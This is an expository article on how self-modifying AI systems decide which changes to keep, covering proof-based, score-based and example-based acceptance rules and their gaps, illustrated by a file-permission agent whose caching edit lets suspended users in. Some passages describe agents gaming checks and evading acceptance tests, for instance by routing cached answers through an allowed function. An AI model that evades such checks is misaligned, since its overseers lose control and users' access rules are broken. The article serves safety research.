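# Specifying acceptable self-modifications by examples, test suites and demonstrations

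## How a system that changes itself decides which changes to keep

Some AI systems can edit their own program code, the written instructions (prompts) that steer a language model, the tools the model can call, or the model's numerical weights. A self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to itself and that affects how it handles later tasks. Many current systems edit only the scaffold and not the weights. The scaffold is the ordinary software around a language model that determines what the model sees and what happens to its answers.

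Changes that a system makes to itself often damage it. When the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, rewrote its own code, only about half of the new versions could still edit code. Every system that changes itself therefore needs a way to decide which changes to keep. The predecessor is the version in use when a change is being considered, and the candidate is the changed version. The acceptance rule is the procedure for deciding whether the candidate replaces the predecessor.

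*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) splits the loop into a solver, which carries out tasks, a proposer, which writes candidates, and a gate, which is the acceptance rule. In each round, the proposer reads the record of earlier rounds and writes a candidate. The gate then compares the candidate with its predecessor by running both on test tasks. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes the predecessor for the next round. Otherwise, the old version stays and the proposer tries again. A common rule, the "greedy gate", accepts a candidate whenever it scores higher than its predecessor on a fixed set of tasks. Each round edits the most recently accepted version, so a harmful change that gets through can impair later rounds.

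### Requiring a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described an earlier and much stricter rule, under which a theoretical machine rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, which describe the hardware, the program's own starting state, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function: typically, the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The proof searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and an attempted proof about it. It hands control to a replacement only when the proof ends in a statement of this form, for some moment t shortly ahead:

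utility of switching to the replacement at t > utility of not switching at t

The right-hand side covers keeping the present code, which would continue to search for better replacements. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for anything the searcher might find later, which is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal. The proof need not calculate the exact value of either side. In one of his examples, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are. He also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine adopts any rewrite that it can prove will not make things worse.

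By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that keeps only the changes it can prove are improvements therefore has to reject any improvement it cannot prove. A real machine also has to reject those it lacks the time or memory to prove.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Whether an extra tool for running tests helps such an agent depends on the task and on how the developers trained the model, and a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove whether the tool will help. Even with such axioms, the proof would apply only to the utility function as written. If that function puts no value on keeping files private, the machine could prove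 a rewrite useful, adopt it and expose private files.

### Requiring a score

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent, built on a language model whose weights stay fixed. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The system puts this agent in an archive, then repeats the same series of steps.

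The system draws a parent from the archive. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded as a request to a software engineer. The parent makes that change to its own code to produce a child. The system runs the child on ten benchmark tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and on fifty more if it can. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these tasks and is one of the two best in the archive is run on 140 more. Every child that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive.

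A high score is thus no condition of entry. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built a later system of the same family, describe the procedure as keeping the version that passes more tests. That is a fair account of the pressure on the search, but the published pseudocode also admits children that score below their parents. The score does its work in the draw of parents, where each agent has the weight

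1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

in which α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children yet gets about 0.047, so the system still picks it roughly half as often.

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source software, with hidden tests that determine whether the agent's repair works. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the smaller subset used to guide the search, it rose more, from 14.0% to 38.0%, as one would expect when the same tasks are used both to pick the winner and to measure it. Some of the gain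 was clearly general, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench reached 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The archive seems to have mattered a good deal. A variant that always edited its latest working version reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench, and one that always edited the best version so far reached 39.7%. The line of descent of the best agent includes two versions that scored below their parents, and a greedy gate would have thrown both away. I would not rest the whole case against greedy rules on this comparison, which

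 comes from one team's set-up. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a contemporary system that also works from its best version, went from 17% to 53% on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

Systems from 2026 have scored much higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only its scaffold. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent in eight days. It kept seven, each after the rewritten agent scored better on hidden evaluations.

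### An agent that edits its own permission check

An agent that works with files on a shared computer can illustrate what an acceptance rule has to catch. Before each file operation, the agent runs a short function that looks up four yes-or-no facts: whether the user owns the file, whether the user belongs to the file's group, whether the file is public, and whether the user's account is suspended. The policy allows the operation if the user is the owner or a group member, or if the file is public, but it always refuses a suspended user. Of the sixteen possible combinations, the policy allows seven and refuses nine.

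The look-ups take time, so the agent, which may edit its own code, proposes to store the answers. The first time a user requests a file, the new function would look up the facts as before and save the answer under the names of the user and the file. When the same user requests that file again, it would read the saved answer instead. The current function is the predecessor, and the new one is the candidate.

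*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies self-modification in real systems. Its experiments keep the editing procedure fixed to isolate what happens to a program's authorization behaviour as the program evolves.

### Saying what is wanted by means of cases

Somebody has to state what the system should do, whether the rule for keeping a change requires a proof or a score. That statement is a formula in the Gödel machine, but in the systems people run in practice it is usually a finite collection of cases.

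An input-output example pairs an input with its correct output, such as "owner, not in the group, private file, not suspended: allow". It specifies the answer for only one of the sixteen combinations of these four facts, and it doesn't restrict the method the function uses or the time it takes.

A test suite is a set of automatic checks, each of which a version passes or fails. Many checks run an input-output example, but a check can also perform several operations in a row or test whether a function finishes within a millisecond. A version must pass these checks, but the suite doesn't constrain anything else about it.

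A demonstration is a recorded course of action, or a before-and-after pair of code, offered as a model. A recording might show an agent that meets a refusal, reports it to the user and stops. A pair of code listings might show an acceptable speed-up that runs the look-ups in parallel and leaves the policy unchanged. Demonstrations can specify the means as well as the result, but not which of their features matter. Nobody can tell from one recording whether the agent must always stop after a refusal or just happened to stop that time.

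People work with cases because they can often judge a single case without being able to state the rule behind all of them. A computer can also run the cases against any candidate, including one with a language model inside. Formal statements are still an option for small problems, and researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, use both examples and logical formulas. The permission policy fits into one line of logic: (owner or group member or public) and not suspended. But that line omits when the four facts have to be true, which matters because of the stored answers.

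Whatever their form, cases need an oracle, the testers' word for a source of correct outputs to check a candidate's answers against. For the permission check, the oracle could be an administrator who knows the policy, a written copy of the policy, or an older program that people already trust.

Suppose the administrator writes out all sixteen combinations with the right answer for each, and a tester runs both versions on them, emptying the store before each example. Both versions get all sixteen right. The administrator then suspends a user whose "allow" is already in the store. At the user's next request, the predecessor looks up the facts and refuses, while the candidate reads the saved answer and lets the user in. This is called underspecification, which means that systems that behave differently can all satisfy the same examples. More examples of the same form would not help, because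 the sixteen already cover every combination. The tester needs an example with two requests and a suspension between them.

A score built on such cases has the same gap. Iacob and colleagues argue that the test defines what counts as progress and so limits what the loop can achieve. Changes that achieve nothing can also pass. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite a robotics study in which the accepted changes repeatedly passed their tests but the robot never succeeded at the target task. They distinguish the signal that guides acceptance from an audit, which is an evaluation that plays no part in acceptance. Of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% report results on tasks not used for selection. Agents may also game a check, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports.

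### Improving something and breaking nothing that matters

The stored answers save time, but they may let suspended users in. An acceptance rule has to determine whether a change improves something and whether it breaks anything that matters. When the candidate fails at something its predecessor did correctly, testers call the failure a regression.

A single score easily merges gains and losses. Suppose the predecessor solves 27 of 60 tasks and the candidate solves 30. The candidate may have gained three tasks and lost none, or gained thirteen and lost ten. It could even have lost all 27 and solved 30 others. A greedy gate treats these cases alike. That may be tolerable for a coding benchmark, where one solved task is worth about as much as another. But a net gain of three tasks is a bad trade if one of the lost tasks was refusing a suspended user.

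Some recent rules set separate requirements for task success and safety. The robot system in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) runs the current version and the candidate three times each on a validation set. It adopts the candidate only if the candidate passes at least three more episodes and is no less safe, where an episode counts as unsafe if any part of the arm or gripper touches the table. Extra successes therefore can't make up for extra collisions, but the system can still adopt a candidate that fails a task the current version passes, if it succeeds at enough new ones.

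The rule in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) requires a candidate change to meet five conditions: a minimum gain on held-out tasks, a minimum level of safety, a limit on added risk, a complete record of where the change came from, and a way to undo it. The candidate cannot alter the thresholds or the tests. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, also treat improving on tasks and retaining existing capabilities as separate criteria.

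Setting separate conditions for speed and safety prevents a gain in speed from making up for a loss of safety, provided that some measurement detects the loss. A change that stores users' permissions between requests would satisfy a "no less safe" condition if each safety test made only a single request. To detect the problem, someone has to think of a test that suspends a user between two requests.

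## Writing input-output examples and finding what they leave open

Programming by example means having a computer write a program from a few input-output examples. Its best-known product is FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. If a user types "(323) 708-7700" next to a cell containing "323-708-7700", FlashFill looks for a program that converts the original cell into what the user typed, then uses it to fill in the rest of the column. It may choose the wrong program, because many different programs can fit one or two examples. Examples written to judge a self-modification have the same problem, and research on programming by example offers ways to measure and reduce it.

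The method needs a language of candidate programs, a set of examples, and a search for any program in the language that gives the right output on all of them. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) gives a small case. The language has a variable x, the constants 0 and 1, addition and multiplication, and the examples map 2 to 4, 3 to 9 and 4 to 16. The search should return x × x, though it may also return x × (x × 1), which is just as good because it computes the same thing.

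The language narrows the choice of expressions here more than the examples do. Every expression in it is a polynomial with non-negative whole-number coefficients, and x² is the only such polynomial that turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9, so the third example is redundant. If the language also allows subtraction, x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits all three examples too, but it turns 5 into 31 instead of 25. An agent that rewrites itself in a general-purpose language such as Python has far more freedom than that.

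### The programs that remain

The version space is the set of all programs, within the chosen language, that agree with the examples given. For a language L and examples that pair each input xᵢ with an output yᵢ, it is

V = { P in L : P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i }

A new example can remove programs from this set but never add any. The set is often far too large to list. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, say it can contain up to 10⁵⁰ programs and store it in a version space algebra, a network with three kinds of node. A leaf lists some programs explicitly. A union node stands for all the programs in the sets below it. A join node has an operator and a set of programs for each argument, and stands for every program that applies the operator to one program from each set.

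Suppose a program joins 25 pieces of text, each of which can be computed in 100 ways. That makes 100²⁵, or 10⁵⁰, possible programs, but with join nodes the algebra needs only 2,500 entries for the pieces. A synthesiser, the system that writes the program, can filter these programs or group them by output without listing them one by one.

The permission check depends on four yes-or-no facts, so it has 16 possible inputs. A rule assigns "allow" or "refuse" to each input, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. A table listing both answers under each input represents all these rules in 32 entries, and each example strikes out one entry.

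Suppose the administrator writes ten examples. Eight cover every combination in which the user is not suspended. In the other two, the policy refuses a suspended user who wants a private file and is not in its group. The user owns the file in one example but not in the other. The table now has 22 entries, which represent 2⁶, or 64, rules. The six open inputs are all suspended users who belong to the file's group or want a public file, and the 64 rules cover every possible combination of answers to them. For example, half the rules grant access to a suspended group member who wants a private file they don't own. If all the rules were equally likely initially, the ten examples provide no information about that input.

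In a narrower language, examples can determine the results for more unseen inputs. Suppose every rule must have the form "not suspended, and at least one of these facts is true", where the list of facts is drawn from owner, group member and public file. Three examples can then determine which of the eight possible rules is meant. None of them needs to cover suspension, because every such rule rejects suspended users. However, this reasoning applies only to candidates that someone has confirmed are in the language, and the agent's proposal to store answers is outside it.

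### Requests in sequence

Only one rule fits all sixteen examples. However, the candidate that stores its answers still gets every example right, and then lets in a user whom the administrator has suspended since the last request. The examples don't rule this out because each pairs one set of facts with one answer and can't include an earlier request.

The input therefore has to be a sequence. If the same user requests the same file twice and the four facts are recorded each time, there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible sequences. The correct answer to the second request depends only on the facts at that moment, but the candidate repeats its first answer. Since the policy allows seven combinations of facts and refuses nine, the candidate is wrong in 7 × 9 + 9 × 7 = 126 sequences. In 63 of these it lets in someone it should refuse, and in seven of those 63 the only change is that the user has been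 suspended.

A tester who drew sequences at random from the 256 would probably find the fault in one or two tries. Real requests are much less likely to reveal it, because permissions seldom change between one request and the next. Nearly every pair of consecutive requests in an ordinary log would come from the 16 sequences in which nothing changes, and the candidate is right on all of those. The administrator can't write out every possible sequence either, since there are already 4,096 for three requests and 16ⁿ for n requests.

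### Choosing the next example

Some sets of examples leave much less open than others of the same size. Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019), in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, measured this with a small language for manipulating lists of whole numbers. They generated five examples for each program in a sample, then searched for a different program, no longer than the original, that fitted all five. When they drew inputs at random from a computed safe range, 15% of the example sets fitted another program. The figure fell to 4% when they used a constraint solver to look for inputs that made individual lines of the program behave in new ways. Two other methods gave 6%.

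In most of the ambiguous sets from the random method, the alternative was the original program without a step that had no visible effect on any of the five examples. For example, five lists might all have their largest number in third position, so they can't distinguish "take the maximum" from "take the third item". The true rates of ambiguity are probably higher, because the search ignored longer programs. A permission check that stores answers is longer than the one it replaces, so this kind of search would miss it.

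A more direct method of choosing examples takes two programs from the version space and finds a distinguishing input, one on which their outputs differ. It gets the correct output from the oracle, discards every program that gives a different one, and repeats until no two remaining programs differ on any input. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes systems that express "these two programs give different outputs" as a logical formula and use a solver to find an input that makes it true. It also describes a refinement that looks for the input that distinguishes the most pairs of programs.

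In the eight-rule language, an unsuspended owner with no other claim to the file is a good input to ask about. Four rules allow the operation and four refuse it, so the input separates 16 of the 28 pairs of rules. An unsuspended user who is both owner and group member, asking for a public file, separates only seven pairs, because seven rules allow the operation and one refuses it. Among the 64 rules that survived the ten examples, each open input splits the remaining rules in half whatever the earlier answers were, so reaching a single rule always takes six questions.

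*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the most informative question is hard in general. Its method samples programs from the version space and asks about the input whose output is most uncertain. Le and colleagues also used sampling when they tried such questions in FlashFill. Their system drew 2,000 consistent programs, grouped them by output, and kept asking until the best remaining question scored below a threshold. It ended with a wrong program on only two of 457 tasks, and on 113 it asked between one and four more questions than it needed. This is an impressive result, though for a language designed for spreadsheet text.

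When a language model writes the code, nobody can list the version space. A common substitute is to have the model write several programs for the same task, run them on the same inputs, and treat any difference in their outputs as a sign that the task description is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this idea on three models from 2025 and found that the programs often share the same wrong reading of the task. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number every time, while the task's tests expect the largest whole number. Such consistent errors affected about 3% of tasks in HumanEval, over 10% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, all widely used sets of programming problems. When the researchers made the MBPP descriptions less clear,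 the rate rose above 50%.

Drawing more versions does not solve this. If 59 independent versions agree on the chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that the next has at most a 5% chance of differing on them. But that only predicts what the model will write next, and the model may make the same mistake every time.

Comparing different models may work better. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios to find gaps in the written specifications meant to govern their behaviour. Where the models' answers differed most, violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common. Disagreement is thus good evidence of a gap, but the lack of it among versions from one model does little to rule one out. An agent that uses the same model to write its candidate and to suggest test inputs may well overlook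 the same thing in both.

If no disagreement turns up, someone has to think of the missing requirement and write it down. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared three ways of specifying a programming task and ran the resulting code on 33 hidden tests. Adding a little structure to the description barely reduced failures. Stating the required behaviours explicitly helped a lot, although even then only one of 24 submissions passed every test. For the permission check, the missing requirement is that each answer must reflect the facts when the request is made. Once the administrator has written that down, they can easily construct an example with a suspension between two requests.

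### Requirements about the code itself

Some requirements do not concern outputs, so no choice of inputs will capture them. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) prove in *Programming Not Only by Example* that no set of examples can exclude an unwanted operation if a program containing it computes exactly the same function as the program the user wants, because examples can only separate programs that compute different functions.

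They illustrate it with the task of finding the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text. The synthesiser's first attempt returns the last two letters, and its second returns two letters at a fixed position. Its third returns the alphabetically smallest of the pairs it considers, which happens to fit every example so far. The user can see at once that the program should not take a minimum, but has to express this by inventing a text whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy". Even that example does not rule out the operation, because a correct program could still end by putting its answer in a one-item list and taking the minimum of that list.

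Peleg and colleagues therefore let users mark parts of the code to keep or remove, and tested this with 32 developers. On one task, building a histogram, ten of the eleven participants who could give only examples accepted a program that was correct but contained unnecessary steps. Each round was quicker when participants marked code (a median of 60 seconds on that task, against 132 with examples), but they needed more rounds, and the total time did not change significantly. On all three tasks, participants who could only mark code ended with a correct program less often than those who gave examples. The two kinds of feedback seem to catch different mistakes.

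An acceptance rule for the permission check could combine input-output examples with restrictions on the code. Examples that record only "allow" or "refuse" cannot exclude a function that gives the right answers but also copies the name of every requested file to a public log. A restriction such as "write nothing outside this function" can exclude it. Demonstrations can also convey requirements of this kind.

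### Ranking the programs that fit

A synthesiser usually has to return a program before the version space has narrowed to one behaviour, so it ranks the remaining programs. One common criterion is simplicity, often measured by length. Another is a prior, an estimate of how likely people are to want each program, which a model can learn from existing code.

Simplicity does not always favour the right program. Among the 64 rules that fit the administrator's ten examples are these two:

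(owner or group member or public) and not suspended

group member or public or (owner and not suspended)

The top line is the policy. The bottom one admits suspended group members and lets suspended users open public files. Both use each fact once and have the same connectives, so they are equally short. Two other rules tie with them in length. A person would probably still guess the policy, because suspensions normally apply to everything. That guess comes from experience with accounts, not from the ten examples or the length of the formula.

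A ranking can also take into account why the user picked these examples. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, treat synthesis as a cooperative game between a speaker, who chooses examples, and a listener, which chooses a program. The calculation has three steps:

L₀(program | example) ∝ fit × prior(program)

S₁(example | program) ∝ L₀(program | example) × prior(example)

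L₁(program | example) ∝ S₁(example | program) × prior(program)

Here fit is 1 if the program agrees with the example and 0 otherwise. L₀ is a literal listener, S₁ is a speaker who tries to be informative to L₀, and L₁ is a listener who takes the speaker's aim into account.

Suppose a user means one of two equally likely patterns. Pattern A matches the text "ab" but not "abc", pattern B matches both, and the user can give only one of these texts as an example of a match. After seeing "ab", L₀ gives each pattern a probability of one half. A speaker who means A has to show "ab". A speaker who means B would show "abc" two times in three, because only B matches it. So after seeing "ab", L₁ gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or three quarters. Vaduguru and colleagues trained neural networks on examples chosen by this kind of reasoning. Eleven people then used examples to convey text patterns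 to several synthesisers, and the one trained this way was right 22.8 percentage points more often than one trained on randomly generated examples.

That gain depends on cooperation between the user, who picks informative examples, and the synthesiser, which returns its best guess at the program the user meant. Le and colleagues caution that ranking is not a complete solution even in this setting. An agent that proposes changes to itself to raise a score chooses among the programs that fit the examples by their effect on that score. If the score counts completed tasks and a refusal ends a task, the best of the 64 rules is the one that allows all six open cases, however unlikely it is that the administrator wanted it. A ranking can influence such an agent only if it is part of the score or the acceptance rule, and the agent then has a reason to look for bad candidates that rank well.

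### Trained models that tie

When a system retrains its own weights, the training data serve as the examples. Many networks fit the data equally well, and the one training produces depends partly on the random seed, a number that controls random choices such as the starting weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

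D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. All scored close to 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a spread of about 0.11 points, but their scores varied far more on corrupted versions of the images. Models that read photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern on a type of camera absent from their training data, as did language models in how far they relied on gender stereotypes. They conclude that testers cannot tell from held-out accuracy which model to trust, and need stress tests aimed at the behaviour they care about. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that decides between two candidate models, which is close to the idea of a distinguishing input.

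Safety behaviour can also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned several language models five times each on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 on a measure of harmfulness depending on the seed. This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result because it does not show that the two versions tied on ordinary tasks. Still, an agent could retrain itself twice by the same recipe and get versions that differ noticeably in how they handle harmful requests.

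Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose making equally accurate models agree by finding regions where their predictions conflict and correcting or reconciling them there. This makes predictions more consistent, but as with the programs that Richter and Papadakis sampled, consistent answers can still be wrong.

Larger models may have less of this problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of language models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' predictions did not. This convergence was slower and less reliable for infrequent words than for frequent ones. If rare situations behave like rare words, two versions of a large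 model will differ mostly on inputs that an ordinary test set rarely includes, such as a second request from a user who has just lost access.

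## Demonstrating the behaviour wanted and the edits allowed

A recording of an agent at work shows how a system should act, while code listings from before and after a change show what kind of edit the system may make to itself. More than one goal could fit the same recording, and the listings do not establish which other edits are allowed.

### Inferring a goal from recorded behaviour

A system could copy the recorded agent that reports a refusal and stops, but the recording would not show what to do in other situations. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer the goal behind the agent's actions, so that the system can pursue the same goal in those situations.

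In ordinary reinforcement learning, an environment consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The learner looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and looks for a reward function that makes it optimal.

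Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gives three algorithms for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero at every step makes every policy equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, but the demonstrator's real goal may not be the one with the widest margin.

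Some of the ambiguity does no harm. Let Φ assign any number to each state, and let γ be the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. The reward function

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

adds something to every step in which action a leads from state s to state s′. Over a whole run, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the −Φ(s) added at the next, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every run from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the same policies stay optimal. For experts who act with some randomness, and rewards that depend only on the state and the action, a potential like Φ is all that behaviour in one environment leaves open, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

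Behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined if the reward can also depend on the outcome of the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that behaviour then determines at most the average reward over outcomes. Suppose an action leads to each of two outcomes half the time. Rewards of 1 and 1 fit the same behaviour as rewards of 11 and −9, because both pairs average 1. If the environment changes so that the first outcome occurs nine times in ten, the average stays at 1 for the first pair but rises to 9 for the second. If an outcome never occurs in the demonstrator's environment, any reward for it fits the behaviour. Wherever the effects of actions have changed, the inferred reward may therefore favour any action.

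The recordings of refusals could easily have this problem. Suppose that none of them includes a readable copy of the refused file. Two reward functions might both give a point for reporting a refusal and subtract a little for each further action, but one adds a large penalty for reading a refused file and the other a large bonus. Reporting and stopping is best under both in every recording, because the file can't be read. If a backup copy is within reach, reading it is best under the second function but not under the first.

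A self-modification can change what is possible. Under the old permission check, a suspended user never gets a file, so no recording made with that check constrains the reward for giving a suspended user one. Once the agent stores the check's answers, a suspended user can get a file.

Demonstrations from varied environments reduce this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward, again for experts who act with some randomness. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert should demonstrate next. Their method first takes the available environments in turn, then picks whichever should add most to what it has learned. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn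 a reward that transferred equally well. One recording in which a backup copy is readable and the agent still stops may be more useful to the administrator than a hundred in which no copy exists.

### When the demonstrator may be making mistakes

These methods assume a known relation between the demonstrator's goals and actions, such as perfect choice or a known amount of random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a demonstrator by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of a pair that fits, because the planner might ignore its input and always produce π. For example, an agent that stops when it is refused a file may respect refusals, or it may want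 the file and be bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that the usual solution, preferring the simplest explanation, favours absurd pairs of reward and planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. One absurd pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does, and has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A program that already contains π needs very little extra code for either. A sensible account, which separates the person's goals from their biases, needs a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it produces the same behaviour with a program of about the same length, so simplicity also doesn't distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants to avoid it.

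The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure the length, and Armstrong and Mindermann make only a semi-formal case that it holds for all reasonable languages. But more recordings would not help, because even an observer who knew the policy completely would face the same problem. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's goals or reasoning that observation alone cannot supply.

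An administrator who stages a recording can vouch that it shows the right behaviour. That assumption seems good enough for a short task such as reporting a refusal, but it is much weaker for logs of ordinary work, where people forget things and take shortcuts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine several imperfect demonstrators. Each one added shrinks the set of rewards that fit, much as each new example shrinks a version space. Their method must be given a figure at the start for how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say this kind of assumption cannot be inferred from the recordings.

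### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when it is trained with the right reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations with trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, and in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

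Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every level used in training, going right had also meant going to the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

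The agent could also have been heading for the wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so that part and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent pursued the coin after it continued learning in the new levels without reward information.

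Variety worked less quickly in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues moved the target around within a corner region during training. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. The rates from such small game-playing networks are weak evidence about current agents, but the same reasoning applies to any demonstrations. If two goals call for the same actions in every demonstration, which goal the agent learns depends on its own tendencies. The researchers knew which feature to vary in CoinRun, whereas an administrator first has to notice that no recording includes a readable backup copy.

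### Learning an edit from before-and-after pairs

Programmers often make the same kind of change in many places, and several tools can learn it from a few instances. *Learning Syntactic Program Transformations from Examples* (Rolim, Soares and colleagues, 2016) describes one called Refazer. It treats each edit as an example, with the old code as input and the new code as output. Refazer searches a special-purpose language of code transformations for those that reproduce the given edits, then ranks the results. On 59 sets of repetitive edits from three large C# projects, it learned the intended transformation in 83% of cases, from 2.8 examples on average.

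Other tools use anti-unification, which finds the narrowest pattern that covers two expressions. It compares them piece by piece, keeps what matches and puts a placeholder where they differ, using the same placeholder whenever the same pair of differing pieces recurs. The survey *Anti-unification and Generalization* (2023) lists Getafix, a Facebook tool that learns bug fixes from earlier ones, among these tools. Getafix repeats the procedure over many past fixes to build a hierarchy of patterns from narrow to broad.

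Suppose the administrator approves two edits that speed up the permission check. Each makes a look-up run at the same time as the others, and the check still waits for all the answers:

owns(user, file) → parallel(owns, user, file)

member(user, file) → parallel(member, user, file)

The two edits differ only in the name of the look-up, and in the same way on both sides of the arrow. The narrowest pattern is therefore

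F(user, file) → parallel(F, user, file)

where F stands for any look-up. The broadest pattern that covers both edits is

X → Y

which lets the agent replace any code with any other code. There are also patterns in between, such as

F(user, file) → G(F, user, file)

which lets it pass the look-up to any function G.

The administrator now marks a third edit as forbidden:

owns(user, file) → saved(owns, user, file)

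Here, the function "saved" returns the answer from the user's previous request. X → Y and the pattern with G both cover this edit, so both are ruled out. The narrowest pattern does not cover it and remains. Approved edits alone could never have ruled out X → Y, because it covers every edit that anyone could approve.

The surviving pattern still rejects some harmless edits, such as running suspended(user) in parallel, because that look-up takes one argument and the pattern requires two. The administrator can fix this by approving that edit too, which widens the pattern to any list of arguments. A more serious fault is that the pattern describes the text of a change, not what the code does. If the agent may also edit the function "parallel", it can make that function return saved answers, and every edit that uses it will still fit the pattern.

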